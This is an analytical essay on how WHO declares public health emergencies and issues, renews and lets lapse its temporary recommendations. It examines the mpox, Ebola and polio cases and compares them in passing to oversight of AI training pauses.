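The members in favour argued that the outbreak met all three criteria in the definition. Cases were rising in a growing number of countries, probably faster than the official counts showed, and nobody fully understood how the virus was now spreading. A few children and pregnant women had caught it, which reminded some members of the early years of HIV. They feared that the virus could establish itself permanently in a world population that had lost most of its immunity to smallpox and its relatives. They also expected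 a declaration to raise money and help poorer countries get vaccines, and thought that WHO should deal with any stigma directly instead of treating it as a reason not to declare an emergency.

The opponents pointed out that WHO's risk assessment had not changed since June. Twelve countries had most of the cases, and some of those showed early signs of a plateau or decline. The illness seemed mild, and health services could still stop the outbreak with measures aimed at the group most affected. Opponents also worried that a declaration would increase hostility towards gay men, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and would create demand for vaccine among people who didn't need it.

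The opponents' first few points concern whether the event was "extraordinary". The others concern the side effects of a declaration, which had also worried the Ebola committee in 2019. In their published reasons, the opponents did not dispute that mpox was spreading internationally. Lawrence Gostin, a global health lawyer, called the majority's position "baffling" because he thought the outbreak so clearly met the criteria, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, a repost of a Science article.

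Tedros sided with the six. He went through the five considerations in Article 12 and described the scientific evidence as insufficient, with many unknowns. He treated the unknowns as a reason for alarm, whereas some members of the COVID-19 committee had treated missing data as a reason to wait. His list differed slightly from the article's because he replaced the questions in Annex 2 with the three criteria from the definition, but this seems unlikely to have changed the result.

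Tedros also said he had acted as a "tie-breaker". Mike Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, added that Tedros was not going against the committee because it had reached no consensus. But there was no tie, because members had split nine to six against what Tedros then did. The Regulations entitled him to do it anyway, so there was little need to play down the disagreement.

By 20 October, the committee itself had reached a consensus that the outbreak still met the criteria, according to PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). This only partly supports Tedros's judgement, because members had three more months of evidence by then and it is easier to continue an emergency than to declare one.

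One expert told Science that a declaration would have been right a month earlier. Reported cases grew by about 13,000 between the first meeting and the announcement, and nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have prevented. Tedros was as responsible for the delay as the committee was, since he could have overruled its advice in June too.

### Ebola in May 2026: a declaration before the committee met

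The Congolese government declared an outbreak of Ebola disease on 15 May 2026, according to EMJ's *79th World Health Assembly*, an article on a website for medical professionals. Tedros declared a PHEIC early on 17 May, after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he acknowledged that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee.

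The evidence that day was limited but worrying. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports hundreds of suspected cases in Ituri but only eight confirmed ones, from 13 initial samples. The two travellers who had tested positive in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, and one had died. At least four health workers in the affected area had died with symptoms suggesting haemorrhagic fever.

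WHO acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the virus and how far it had spread, and it knew little about how the cases were connected. It still argued that the numbers pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. Eight of the first 13 samples, collected from several places, were positive, so testing had probably found only a small share of the infections. Two unconnected cases had also appeared in a distant capital. Most infected people do not travel that far, so there were probably many more undetected cases elsewhere.

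The original statement wrongly included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, in someone who had returned from Ituri. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day. The mistake did little to weaken the argument, which rested mainly on evidence from Ituri and Kampala, but it is the kind of error to expect when officials act within two days.

Events soon supported WHO's inference. By 20 May, laboratories had confirmed 51 cases in the DRC, and the number of suspected cases had more than doubled to almost 600, with 139 suspected deaths. The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone noticed it, so much of that increase must have come from wider testing, as WHO had predicted on 17 May.

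The committee met on 19 May. In a speech to the World Health Assembly that day, Tedros said that he had not acted lightly and that the committee would advise on temporary recommendations (WHO, 2026). The members also agreed that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Tedros issued the temporary recommendations on 22 May in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

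Tedros therefore gained two days by not waiting. This is less than the word "unprecedented" might suggest, and a committee could perhaps have met sooner, as the first H1N1 committee did within 48 hours in 2009. But WHO published provisional advice with the declaration, which gave governments five days to start work before the formal recommendations arrived.

The committee's agreement is also weaker evidence than it would have been before the Director-General raised the alarm. Members who disagreed on 19 May would have had to ask him to withdraw a public alarm in the middle of the World Health Assembly. The case was strong, and they may well have agreed on the merits, but their meeting did little to test whether a committee would oppose a Director-General who had already made up his mind.

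### The arguments for a single decision-maker

The most obvious advantage of leaving the decision to the Director-General is speed. One person can decide over a weekend, while a committee needs experts from several continents, documents for them to read and time to argue, and may still not reach an answer, as in July 2022.

But the worst delays happened because the Director-General followed committees that advised against a declaration, not because meetings were slow. He did this repeatedly in the Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2018–19 and again in January 2020, although he had the power to act earlier. A single decision-maker is faster only if willing to act without the experts' backing, and the two clear examples of this are both from the last few years.

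One person is also easier to hold responsible than a committee whose members speak in confidence. Tedros took questions from journalists within minutes of announcing the mpox decision, including one about how the members had split. But a government that disagrees with a determination can do little about it, because the Regulations contain no special appeal. An affected state may propose an end to the emergency and argue for it before the committee. Disputes between states and WHO over the Regulations go to the Health Assembly, which meets yearly, so an outbreak may have ended or become a pandemic by then.

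### The arguments against

The most serious worry is political pressure. WHO depends on the affected government for case reports and access to the outbreak, so a Director-General has reasons not to offend it. The Regulations reduce the government's leverage by setting a 48-hour limit and giving it no veto, but it keeps some, because the quick route that Tedros used in 2026 is available only when the affected states agree. Tedros thanked the DRC and Uganda for being frank about their outbreak, but a government that wanted to play down an epidemic could refuse and force WHO onto the slower route when speed might matter most. Giving the committee the final say would not obviously be safer, because its members can also come under pressure, which was Chan's stated reason for keeping their names secret in 2009.

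Critics can also object that one person's reasons are hard to examine. When a journalist asked what Tedros had been weighing over mpox, Ryan answered first and said he did not pretend to know. The written report of that decision gave the committee's arguments at length but covered Tedros's reasoning in a few general sentences, and he explained it properly only in his spoken remarks. The 2026 declaration was better because it gave evidence for each of the three criteria, so an outsider could check the argument.

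The checks on the Director-General remain weak. The same person chooses the advisers, sets their agenda, proposes the recommendations they discuss and then decides whether to follow their advice. The usual defence is that the recommendations are not binding, so governments can ignore any they think are wrong. This defence would not apply to a body with the power to halt an AI company's training run, so such a body would need stronger checks.

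When governments adopted the 2024 amendments, they asked the Director-General for a further safeguard, a risk assessment approach to inform future determinations, according to WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*. They also asked the Director-General to review it regularly in consultation with member states. Outsiders could judge decisions against a published method, but the Director-General would still write it.

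## What a temporary recommendation is and what it binds states to

Article 1 of the Regulations defines a temporary recommendation as "non-binding advice" that WHO issues in response to a PHEIC, for a limited time and a specific risk. The advice should reduce the international spread of disease and minimize interference with international traffic, which includes trade and travel. These aims often conflict, because closing a border may slow a disease but may also badly damage the country on the other side.

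A government that disregards a temporary recommendation does not break the Regulations. But if it restricts travel or trade more than WHO advises, it has binding duties under Article 43.

WHO can give advice without declaring a PHEIC. When the Ebola committee advised against a declaration in June 2019, it still strongly urged governments to follow a list of measures, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019).

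A formal recommendation has legal effects that ordinary advice lacks, although states don't have to follow it. Under the text that WHO circulated in 2024, states may generally demand only the health documents that the Regulations or a WHO recommendation provides for, so a recommendation can let them require a certificate that they otherwise couldn't. A state that adopts a recommended measure must take all practicable steps to make airlines and shipping companies comply with it. A state that turns travellers away on WHO's recommendation is exempt from the usual duty to justify its decision to WHO within 48 hours.

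### What the Director-General has to weigh

Once there is a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. Article 17 lists what he or she has to consider:

- the views of the states directly concerned;
- the Emergency Committee's advice;
- scientific principles and the available evidence;
- whether a less restrictive or less intrusive measure would protect health well enough;
- the availability of vaccines, medicines and other health products, which the 2024 amendments added;
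- international standards and the work of other international organizations, as far as time allows;
- any other information specific to the event.

The fourth item is a test of proportionality. WHO should not advise closing an airport if checking passengers for fever would be enough. But the test is fairly weak, because the Director-General only has to "consider" milder alternatives, and the Regulations don't define the "appropriate level of health protection" that an alternative must achieve.

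Article 17 covers issuing, modifying and terminating a recommendation, but not extending one unchanged. The omission is odd because an unchanged extension is probably the decision most likely to become routine.

Article 18 lists advice that WHO can give states. It has thirteen entries for people, the first of which is that "no specific health measures are advised". Others include medical examinations, proof of vaccination, quarantine, contact tracing and exit screening. WHO can also recommend that states refuse entry to people who are infected or "suspect", meaning that a state considers them exposed, or possibly exposed, to the disease. A similar list for goods and vehicles ranges from no measures to seizure and destruction. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO must take account, as appropriate, of the need to let health workers travel and to keep food and medical supplies moving.

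Refusing entry is therefore something WHO may recommend. When it doesn't, as in May 2026, it has made a judgement about that outbreak.

### The recommendations of 22 May 2026

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) divides states into three groups.

| States | WHO's risk assessment | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| DRC and Uganda | Very high for the DRC, high for Uganda | Find and isolate cases, monitor contacts for 21 days, screen departing travellers |
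| States with a land border with either | High | Search actively for cases, prepare laboratories and response teams |
| All others | Low | Inform travellers, prepare to detect and treat imported cases |

WHO advised the DRC and Uganda to screen travellers at every airport, port and land crossing. At a minimum, officials would ask about possible exposure and take each person's temperature. Trained staff in protective equipment would further assess anyone with a fever for Ebola risk. Anyone whose illness looked like Ebola would not be allowed to travel, except for a medical evacuation, and neither would known contacts of patients.

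Exit screening puts most of the work on the country with the outbreak, so that other countries have less reason to restrict everyone coming from there. It can miss people who are infected but not yet ill, especially if they don't know or won't admit that they were exposed. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reports that, in October, two travellers who had passed through Uganda tested positive on reaching Kenya and Nigeria. Any screening on the way had failed to stop them. One had been in the DRC, and the other was suspected of having been there.

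Much of the advice to the two affected countries went well beyond the measures listed in Article 18. WHO wanted them to pay health workers on time, negotiate safe corridors for responders, arrange burials that families could attend, and run clinical trials of vaccines and treatments.

WHO told the other two groups that it did not recommend suspending flights from the affected countries or denying entry to people arriving from them. Read literally, this is milder than advising against these measures, but WHO clearly meant to discourage them. Four days later, it published *Implementation of border health and international travel-related temporary recommendations* (2026), a seven-page note for states without a land border with the affected areas. The note covers alternatives to a ban, such as airport contingency plans, staff training, traveller health forms and contact tracing.

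If a case appeared in a country in the second or third group, the advice for affected states immediately applied to that country, without a new decision by WHO.

WHO also asked all states to report quarterly on how they were carrying out the recommendations and what difficulties they had met, and to report any measure that affected international traffic. These reports could help the Director-General decide what to renew or change. But both requests are part of the recommendations, so they do not bind states.

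### The duties in Article 43

Article 43 covers "additional health measures", which differ from or go beyond what WHO recommends. A state may adopt such a measure if it gives at least as much protection as WHO's recommendations, is otherwise consistent with the Regulations, and is no more restrictive or intrusive than reasonably available alternatives. A state that adopts one has the following duties.

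| Paragraph | What the state must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 43(2) | Base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific WHO advice | Before it acts |
| 43(3) | Give WHO its public health reasons and the relevant scientific information | If the measure significantly interferes with traffic |
| 43(5) | Inform WHO of the measure and the health rationale for it | Within 48 hours of implementing it, if it significantly interferes with traffic and WHO has not recommended it |
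| 43(6) | Review the measure in light of WHO's advice and the criteria in 43(2) | Within three months |

"Significant interference" generally means refusing entry or departure to travellers, goods or vehicles, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. A two-hour queue for temperature checks would not count, but a compulsory 21-day quarantine probably would. A government could still argue that quarantining a traveller after arrival does not refuse or delay entry.

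The duty to have a scientific basis allows a state to rely on "the available information", including information from WHO, when the evidence of a risk is insufficient. Governments can therefore act early on weak evidence, much as the Director-General can when declaring an emergency.

The definition of a "health measure" also leaves a gap, because it excludes law enforcement and security measures. A government that stops issuing visas without giving a health reason could claim that Article 43 does not apply. Pulse Uganda's *List* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates had banned Ugandans from applying for tourist visas and work permits and had given no official reason.

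WHO has few means of responding to a measure it considers unjustified. It must share the state's reasons with other states, and it may "request" that the state reconsider. A country harmed by the measure can ask for consultations, which stay confidential unless the states involved agree otherwise. The 2024 amendments allow the Director-General to help with these consultations, but they have no deadline, and a government that fails to report faces no penalty.

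### A ban on arrivals from Uganda

Suppose that from 22 May 2026 a distant country bars foreigners who have been in Uganda in the previous 21 days. The United States did something close to this when its public health agency, the CDC, suspended the entry of specified foreign nationals who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan (CDC, 2026).

Refusing entry is significant interference, and WHO had not recommended this ban. The government would therefore have until 24 May to inform WHO of it and explain the health reasons.

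The government would have some evidence to cite in the letter. The virus had no approved vaccine or treatment, nobody knew how far it had spread, and exit screening could miss people who were not yet ill. But Uganda had reported only two confirmed cases, both traceable to the DRC, and neither patient was known to have infected anyone else. WHO rated the risk to distant countries as low. The government could probably still meet the evidence requirement, because "available information" is enough.

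The requirement to use the least restrictive measure is harder to meet. Governments normally have to let their own citizens come home, and Canada told returning citizens and residents to isolate for 21 days. If isolation gives enough protection when a citizen arrives from Uganda, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough for a foreigner. The government might answer that it can supervise a small number of returning citizens but not every visitor, or that it wants no imported cases at all, in which case a ban could be the only measure strict enough. The Regulations don't specify who decides what level of protection is "appropriate".

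Exceptions would strengthen the government's case. In the August version of its order, CDC (2026) let customs officers admit people with a supervisor's approval, for reasons that included humanitarian and public health concerns.

WHO and Uganda both objected to the travel restrictions in June 2026. In Kampala on 8 June, Tedros asked the countries that had imposed them to reconsider. He said that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy but did little to stop the disease, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). He was speaking to journalists, so his request was not binding, but a formal request under Article 43 would not have been binding either. Four days later, Uganda's health ministry discussed the restrictions with ambassadors and airlines. Diana Atwine, the ministry's most senior official, called the restrictions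 "not commensurate with the actual risk", according to The Straits Times' *Uganda slams ‘unfair’ Ebola air travel restrictions*.

The government had to review its ban by 22 August, and by then Uganda's situation was much better. The country had confirmed 20 cases in total, five of them infected locally, according to ATTA (2026), a travel trade body. WHO had recorded no new cases there since 16 July, and by mid-August it listed only the DRC in the highest-risk group. Uganda's outbreak officially ended on 27 August.

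A government that applied the criteria honestly would have struggled to justify keeping the ban on everyone from Uganda. It could instead have banned only people who had recently been in the DRC, whatever route they took. The October cases in Kenya and Nigeria suggest that indirect travel from the DRC was a real risk. Xinhua reported that Uganda itself then barred travellers who had been in the DRC from transiting through Uganda. Because that measure also refuses entry to travellers, Uganda had to explain it to WHO unless WHO had recommended it.

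However, Article 43 requires only a review. WHO's advice lapses after three months unless the Director-General renews it, but a national ban can continue until the government lifts it. Some governments set their own expiry dates. CDC continued the US suspension on 21 June, 13 July and 12 August, the last time for 30 days. Because the suspension had an expiry date, officials had to reconsider it more often than Article 43 would have required, though they continued it each time.

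### Whether the recommendations should bind states

The argument for binding recommendations is that ministers who ignore WHO and close a border look careful to their own voters, while the lost trade and tourism hurt a country whose people can't vote them out. Atwine made a related point, saying that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly". If Uganda is punished for reporting promptly, the next government with an outbreak may delay its report.

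The 2026 epidemic is good evidence for the first part of this argument. By the end of May, several governments had barred travellers from Uganda, although WHO had not recommended it. The evidence that bans discourage reporting is weaker, because Uganda kept reporting its cases. That effect might appear only in a later outbreak, in a country that had seen what happened to Uganda.

The bans also don't show that governments would have obeyed a binding rule. The duties in Article 43 are already binding, yet a government can ignore them without penalty. Deleting "non-binding" from Article 1 would probably change little unless states also agreed on a means of enforcement.

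Defenders of the present system can reply that states would never have given WHO binding power. The Regulations support this view. Article 3 affirms the sovereign right of states to make their own health laws, and Article 43 preserves their freedom to go further than WHO advises. Reactions to the 2024 amendments also support this view, since some states rejected them over sovereignty even though they left WHO's recommendations non-binding.

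This is indirect evidence about what states would have accepted in 2005. They did accept a binding duty to report certain outbreaks within 24 hours, which is also intrusive and can be expensive for the reporting country. The reply is therefore convincing against a general power to give governments orders, but less convincing against a narrow rule on travel bans.

Another reply is that states might have accepted a binding power but let WHO declare emergencies less often. The best support is the June 2019 meeting on Ebola, where the committee worried about the side effects of a declaration and advised against one. A committee that hesitates when the recommendations are voluntary might hesitate more if they were binding on almost every country.

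But the same meeting can support the opposite conclusion. The committee strongly repeated its earlier advice against travel and trade restrictions, so its members probably worried, among other things, that declaring an emergency would lead countries to close their borders. If WHO could have forbidden these closures, the members would have had one less reason to advise against declaring an emergency.

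The effects of a binding power would therefore depend on which recommendations it covered. Binding force would make little sense for measures inside an affected country. The committee described eastern DRC in May 2026 as one of the most challenging operational environments possible, and WHO qualified some of its advice with "as appropriate" or "when feasible". It would be unfair to hold a government in breach of a treaty because its health workers can't reach patients safely. Governments would also bargain over a binding list, which would probably make it shorter and vaguer.

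A rule against unjustified entry bans would be more practical, since a government can comply by not imposing one. Article 43 already comes close to such a rule. It resembles "comply or explain" in company law, under which a firm may depart from a code of conduct if it gives its reasons. But companies usually have to explain themselves in public, while governments explain themselves to WHO, which only has to share the explanation with other governments. Requiring governments to publish their reasons within the same 48 hours would be a small burden and would leave them in control of their borders.

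## Expiry after three months, renewal, and the limit on renewals

Article 15(3) of the Regulations governs how long temporary recommendations last. In the text that WHO circulated in 2024, it contains three rules:

- Temporary recommendations "shall automatically expire three months after their issuance". The Director-General can also terminate them at any time, after hearing the committee.
- The Director-General may modify them, or extend them "for additional periods of up to three months".
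- They "may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly" after the determination of the emergency to which they relate.

Each extension can last up to three months, so a Director-General could extend a recommendation for six weeks and then look at it again. Only the Assembly's calendar limits the number of extensions, so the limit depends on when the Director-General determines the emergency, not on the disease. The Assembly usually meets in May. If the determination comes just before it opens, the second Assembly is about a year away, which leaves room for the original term and three full extensions. If the determination comes just after it closes, the second Assembly is almost two years away, which leaves room for seven.

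The Bundibugyo epidemic is near the short end of this range, because the 79th World Health Assembly was sitting two days after the determination, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. If that Assembly counts as the first after the determination, recommendations about the epidemic cannot continue beyond the 2027 Assembly.

Article 15(3) refers to the committee procedure for terminating a recommendation but not for extending one. This leaves some room to argue that the Director-General can extend recommendations between committee meetings, which would be useful when a committee meets late. Article 17 has a similar omission, which the 2024 amendments partly make up for. Article 13 now requires the Director-General to consider the available assessments of vaccine and medicine supplies when extending recommendations, as well as when issuing or changing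 them.

### The emergency and the advice run on separate clocks

The emergency itself has no fixed term. Under Article 12(5), it ends only when the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and hearing the committee's views, decides that the event no longer meets the definition.

Under Article 15(1), the Director-General can also extend temporary recommendations after an emergency ends, or issue new ones to help states prevent the disease from returning or detect it quickly if it does. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) reports that Tedros ended the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies in May 2023, but that temporary recommendations for both stayed in place for three more months.

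If officials do nothing, the temporary recommendations expire but the emergency continues, so a country can be in an emergency with no current recommendations. Recommendations can also be in force when there is no emergency.

### The renewals of 2026

The 2026 Ebola emergency illustrates both time limits. The expiry dates below come from adding three months to each date of issue.

| Date | The emergency | The recommendations |
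|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Determined, with no end date | Provisional advice only |
| 22 May | Continues | First set, expiring 22 August |
| 18 August | Committee meets, Tedros confirms the PHEIC | No change |
| 24 August | Continues | Second set, expiring 24 November |
| 17–18 November | Committee meets, Tedros confirms the PHEIC | No change |
| 25 November | Continues | Third set, expiring 25 February 2027 |

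The committee's second meeting, on 18 August, lasted five hours. The same day, Tedros wrote on X that the outbreak was still a PHEIC and that updated recommendations would follow "in the coming days", as Bir and Taştan Sevinç (2026) report in *WHO chief says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains 'public health emergency'*. He issued them on 24 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

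The three months for the first set of temporary recommendations ended on Saturday 22 August, and the second set came out on Monday 24 August. Unless Tedros extended the first set separately, no temporary recommendations were in force on Sunday 23 August. He had confirmed the emergency before he renewed the recommendations, although only the recommendations had a deadline.

The weekend gap between the two sets of recommendations probably had no practical effect, since the lapse gave health workers in Ituri no reason to stop tracing contacts. But WHO labelled many items in the second set "Extended", and strictly speaking a Director-General can't extend recommendations that have already expired, only reissue them. The same mistake would be more serious with a binding rule, because a company under a training pause could lawfully resume training during the gap.

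The November renewal was closer to the deadline. The second set of recommendations expired on 24 November, and RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026) dates the third set to 25 November, two days before WHO's press release. If the second set remained in force through the end of 24 November, the third began just as the second ended.

There may have been a longer gap between mpox recommendations the year before. WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) reports that Tedros issued a set on 27 February 2025, so its three months ended on 27 May. The committee did not meet again until 5 June, after which WHO (2025) published a revised set. An interim extension may have covered the gap of at least nine days. If there wasn't one, WHO was treating three months as the approximate time for a review rather than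 as a fixed expiry date.

### How much of the advice changed

Renewing a recommendation can mean reconsidering it or just changing the date. Readers can tell which happened in the second Ebola set, because WHO (2026) labelled each item by comparison with the set of 22 May. The advice to the DRC begins with four groups of recommendations, on coordination, community engagement, surveillance and laboratories, and burials. They contain 19 main recommendations, with the following labels.

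| WHO's label | Number |
|---|---|
| Extended | 6 |
| Extended with rephrasing | 7 |
| Modified | 1 |
| New | 5 |

WHO therefore kept 13 of the 19 recommendations in substance. It also made one of the five "new" ones by splitting an earlier recommendation in two.

The other four look like responses to problems that had come up since May. WHO asked the DRC to make it easier for foreign responders to enter and leave, speed up customs clearance for supplies, and build community engagement into the lowest level of the response. It also asked for an investigation of every death outside a treatment centre, partly to learn why communities were reluctant to accept safe burials. Separately, WHO added a section on social measures, mass gatherings and movement within the country, and the strictest advice no longer applied to Uganda.

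The committee had good reason to keep most of its advice. Kazinform's *世卫组织：刚果（金）埃博拉疫情仍构成突发公共卫生事件 但未达到“大流行”门槛* (2026) reports that the committee saw no evidence of a fundamental change in the virus or the way it spread, and wanted countries to carry out proven measures faster. The DRC had reported about 5,000 cases, and the true number of infections, based on modelling, might be three to four times higher. The committee warned that the epidemic could outgrow the West African one of 2014–16, which had 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths. More than two thousand people had already died, so nobody could reasonably have argued for letting the advice lapse. The August review could therefore improve the recommendations, but it did not test whether WHO would end them.

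The November recommendations also had new emphases. RTTNews reports that WHO wanted faster trials of vaccines and treatments, under strict safety and ethical rules, and clear explanations of the trials for local people. WHO also asked countries outside the DRC to strengthen checks on travellers who might have been exposed, probably because infected travellers had reached Kenya and Nigeria in October.

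### Polio's forty-six meetings

Polio is a better test because the disease is neither getting out of control nor going away. When the Director-General declared the polio emergency on 5 May 2014, she asked the committee to reassess it every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency status*. The committee held its forty-sixth meeting on 30 September 2026, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio* (2026), a British travel advice page. The average interval between meetings was therefore 3.3 months, slightly longer than the recommendations' three-month term.

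The polio committee now repeats its main conclusion from meeting to meeting. In June 2025, members unanimously agreed that the spread of polio was still a PHEIC and recommended extending the temporary recommendations for another three months (WHO, 2025). They unanimously reached the same conclusion in May 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026).

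The reviews do change which countries the advice applies to. WHO's *Statement of 41rst meeting of polio IHR* (2025) divides states into three categories. Two are for infected states from which the virus could spread abroad, one for wild poliovirus and the other for vaccine-derived strains. These strains descend from the weakened live virus in oral vaccine and can circulate where too few people are vaccinated. The third category is for states that had an infection within the last 24 months. The committee also sets the criteria a country must meet before WHO stops treating it as infected.

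Countries move between these categories often. TravelHealthPro lists 21 countries and territories whose status changed in the statement from the forty-sixth meeting. A new status can change the vaccination advice for travellers, so the reviews have practical effects even when the conclusion stays the same. The reviews are more like updates to a list of countries than decisions about whether to keep the list.

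WHO has also become slower to publish the results. The dates for the forty-fourth meeting in the table below come from Vax Before Travel's *30 Countries At-Risk For Poliovirus Transmission* (2026), and the other dates come from WHO's statements and TravelHealthPro.

| Polio meeting | Held | Statement published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35th | 3 May 2023 | 12 May 2023 | 9 days |
| 42nd | 18 June 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 40 days |
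| 44th | 14 January 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 49 days |
| 45th | 14 May 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 103 days |
| 46th | 30 September 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 44 days |

The forty-fifth meeting is the most striking case. The Director-General followed its advice and extended the recommendations from 21 August, 99 days after the members met, so the advice was already more than three months old when the new three-month term began.

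The situation was also changing. The assessment that Daily Pakistan reported in August counted four cases of wild polio in 2026, three in Afghanistan and one in Pakistan. Later in the year, *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) put the total at 49. The higher figure would have been unlikely to lead the committee to end the emergency. But a three-month term is supposed to keep the advice up to date with the evidence, and in this case it did not.

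The recommendations may also have lapsed before August. If the extension after the forty-fourth meeting began by 4 March, when WHO published the outcome, it would have expired by early June, about eleven weeks before the next known extension. Only an interim extension could have kept the recommendations in force during those weeks.

### Recommendations past the second Assembly

On a plain reading of Article 15(3), the polio recommendations should have ended in May 2015, at the second World Health Assembly after the emergency was determined. The first Assembly met later in the same month as the determination. The recommendations have continued for more than eleven years since May 2015.

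COVID-19 is a second example. The Director-General declared the emergency on 30 January 2020, so the limit on renewals was the second Assembly after that, in 2021. Temporary recommendations remained in place until August 2023, more than two years past the limit. WHO did keep to the schedule of renewals, and the committee met thirteen more times in the 39 months between the declaration and the end of the emergency, an average of once every three months.

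The H1N1 emergency also outlasted its second Assembly, by about three months. The limit applies only to temporary recommendations, so this did not in itself break the rule. But the rule can leave a Director-General with an open emergency and no power to issue or extend temporary recommendations for it.

There are at least two ways to argue that the later polio and COVID-19 recommendations were lawful. One is that the Director-General makes a fresh determination after each review, and each determination restarts the count of Assemblies. WHO's wording gives this some support. After the forty-first polio meeting, the Director-General "determined" on 9 April 2025 that the situation "continues to constitute" a PHEIC. On this reading, the limit would still stop recommendations from continuing indefinitely after an emergency had ended.

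However, this reading would remove the limit where it seems most necessary. A Director-General could keep temporary recommendations going for decades by confirming the emergency every three months. The reading also fits awkwardly with Article 12(5), under which an emergency continues until the Director-General ends it and so does not need to be determined again.

The other argument is that each renewed set consists of new recommendations, so no single recommendation continues past the limit. This argument is weaker because Article 15(3) links the limit to the emergency to which the recommendations "relate", and a new set about polio relates to the same emergency as the old one. WHO also describes its polio decisions as extensions.

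WHO's wording doesn't show that it relies on the first argument. Nannini is a legal officer at WHO, though she wrote the article with Burci in a personal capacity. They say temporary recommendations expire after three months unless WHO renews them, and they mention polio's long emergency, but they don't discuss the second-Assembly limit.

The limit may have had so little effect because the recommendations are not binding. A government that dislikes an old recommendation can ignore it, which is easier than starting a legal dispute with WHO over whether it should still exist. If the recommendations were binding, some government or airline would probably have challenged the polio renewals years ago.

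The limit still seems to have a sensible purpose. The Regulations provide separately for standing recommendations, WHO's advice on long-term risks, which the Director-General must submit to the Assembly. Nannini and Burci think the drafters probably wanted governments to have some political oversight of measures that could affect trade and travel for a long time. The second-Assembly limit would have moved old emergency advice into that procedure or ended it. When WHO keeps renewing temporary recommendations instead, the same Director-General and committee keep making the decisions.

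### Whether expiry forces a fresh justification

The usual argument for an expiry date has four premises:

1. If nobody acts, the measure ends.
2. Anyone who wants to keep it must therefore make a decision by a known date.
3. That decision will use evidence that has arrived since the last one.
4. The people deciding are willing to let the measure end if the evidence no longer supports it.

If all four are true, a measure should last only as long as there is a good case for it.

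WHO's temporary recommendations formally expire if nobody renews them, but in practice their end has depended on whether anyone treats them as expired. The possible gap in August 2026 seems to have had no practical effect, and the polio recommendations continued past a limit that should have been just as automatic. Automatic expiry puts pressure on a decision-maker only if somebody loses something when the deadline passes.

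The known expiry date has worked better. Committees have met roughly every three months for years, even when public attention was elsewhere. The expiry rule gives officials a reason to hold these meetings. WHO could schedule quarterly meetings without the rule, but officials could cancel them more easily if nothing depended on them.

Committees have also usually had new evidence to consider at each review. At the mpox meeting of February 2025, WHO reported that since the committee's November meeting, seven countries and territories had found their first cases. Fighting in the DRC had forced response teams to move staff and had cut them off from some patients. The United States, which had pledged a third of the money for the global response, had paused its financial support. A committee that met only once a year would have learned of these problems too late to adjust its advice. The 2026 polio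 extension is the exception, because it came so long after the committee met.

Committees' willingness to stop is much less certain. A member who advises ending an emergency may be blamed if the disease spreads the next month, while advising three more months carries very little risk. The short term makes this worse because each renewal is a small decision. No polio committee has ever had to decide whether twelve years of emergency would be justified. Each one considered only the next three months and reasonably chose to continue.

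Directors-General have nevertheless ended seven emergencies, so renewal isn't inevitable. It seems to become routine when a threat shrinks without disappearing, because there is never an obvious moment to stop.

Nannini and Burci report that in December 2023 the polio committee itself acknowledged concerns about the length of the emergency and the importance of exploring alternatives, such as asking a Review Committee about standing recommendations. Nine meetings later, polio was still an emergency. Apparently, reviewers can recognize a problem of this kind and still be unable to solve it if they then face the same choice with the same risks.

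The second-Assembly limit could have solved this problem by taking the decision away from a committee that had got used to approving renewals, at a point when a year or two of evidence was available. Short terms work well for keeping advice up to date, as the Ebola and mpox reviews show, but less well for deciding whether an emergency measure should continue at all. For that purpose, a firm limit on the number of renewals would probably do more than shortening each one.

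### Whether polio should still be an emergency

One argument for keeping the polio emergency open is that the virus is still circulating. Memish and Ahmed count 42 cases of wild polio in Afghanistan in 2026, compared with 21 in the whole of 2025. Pakistan's cases fell from 31 to seven, so the two countries together had almost as many cases as in the previous year. The virus continues to spread across their shared border, and WHO effectively treats them as one area of transmission.

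Case counts also understate the danger. Daily Pakistan reports that 57 environmental samples from Pakistan had tested positive in 2026, although the country had recorded only one case by then. Vaccinators could not reach about 250,000 children in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, near the Afghan border, mainly because of insecurity. The committee warned against treating a fall in cases or positive samples as proof that vaccination was good enough to eradicate the disease.

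Polio eradication is an unusual goal because most of the benefit of the last few years' work depends on achieving it. Wild polio cases have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1988, but Memish and Ahmed also describe outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus in countries such as Somalia and Yemen. If governments relaxed their efforts now, polio could return to places that spent decades getting rid of it. Ending the emergency would also remove the basis for extending temporary recommendations indefinitely, including the advice on vaccinating travellers.

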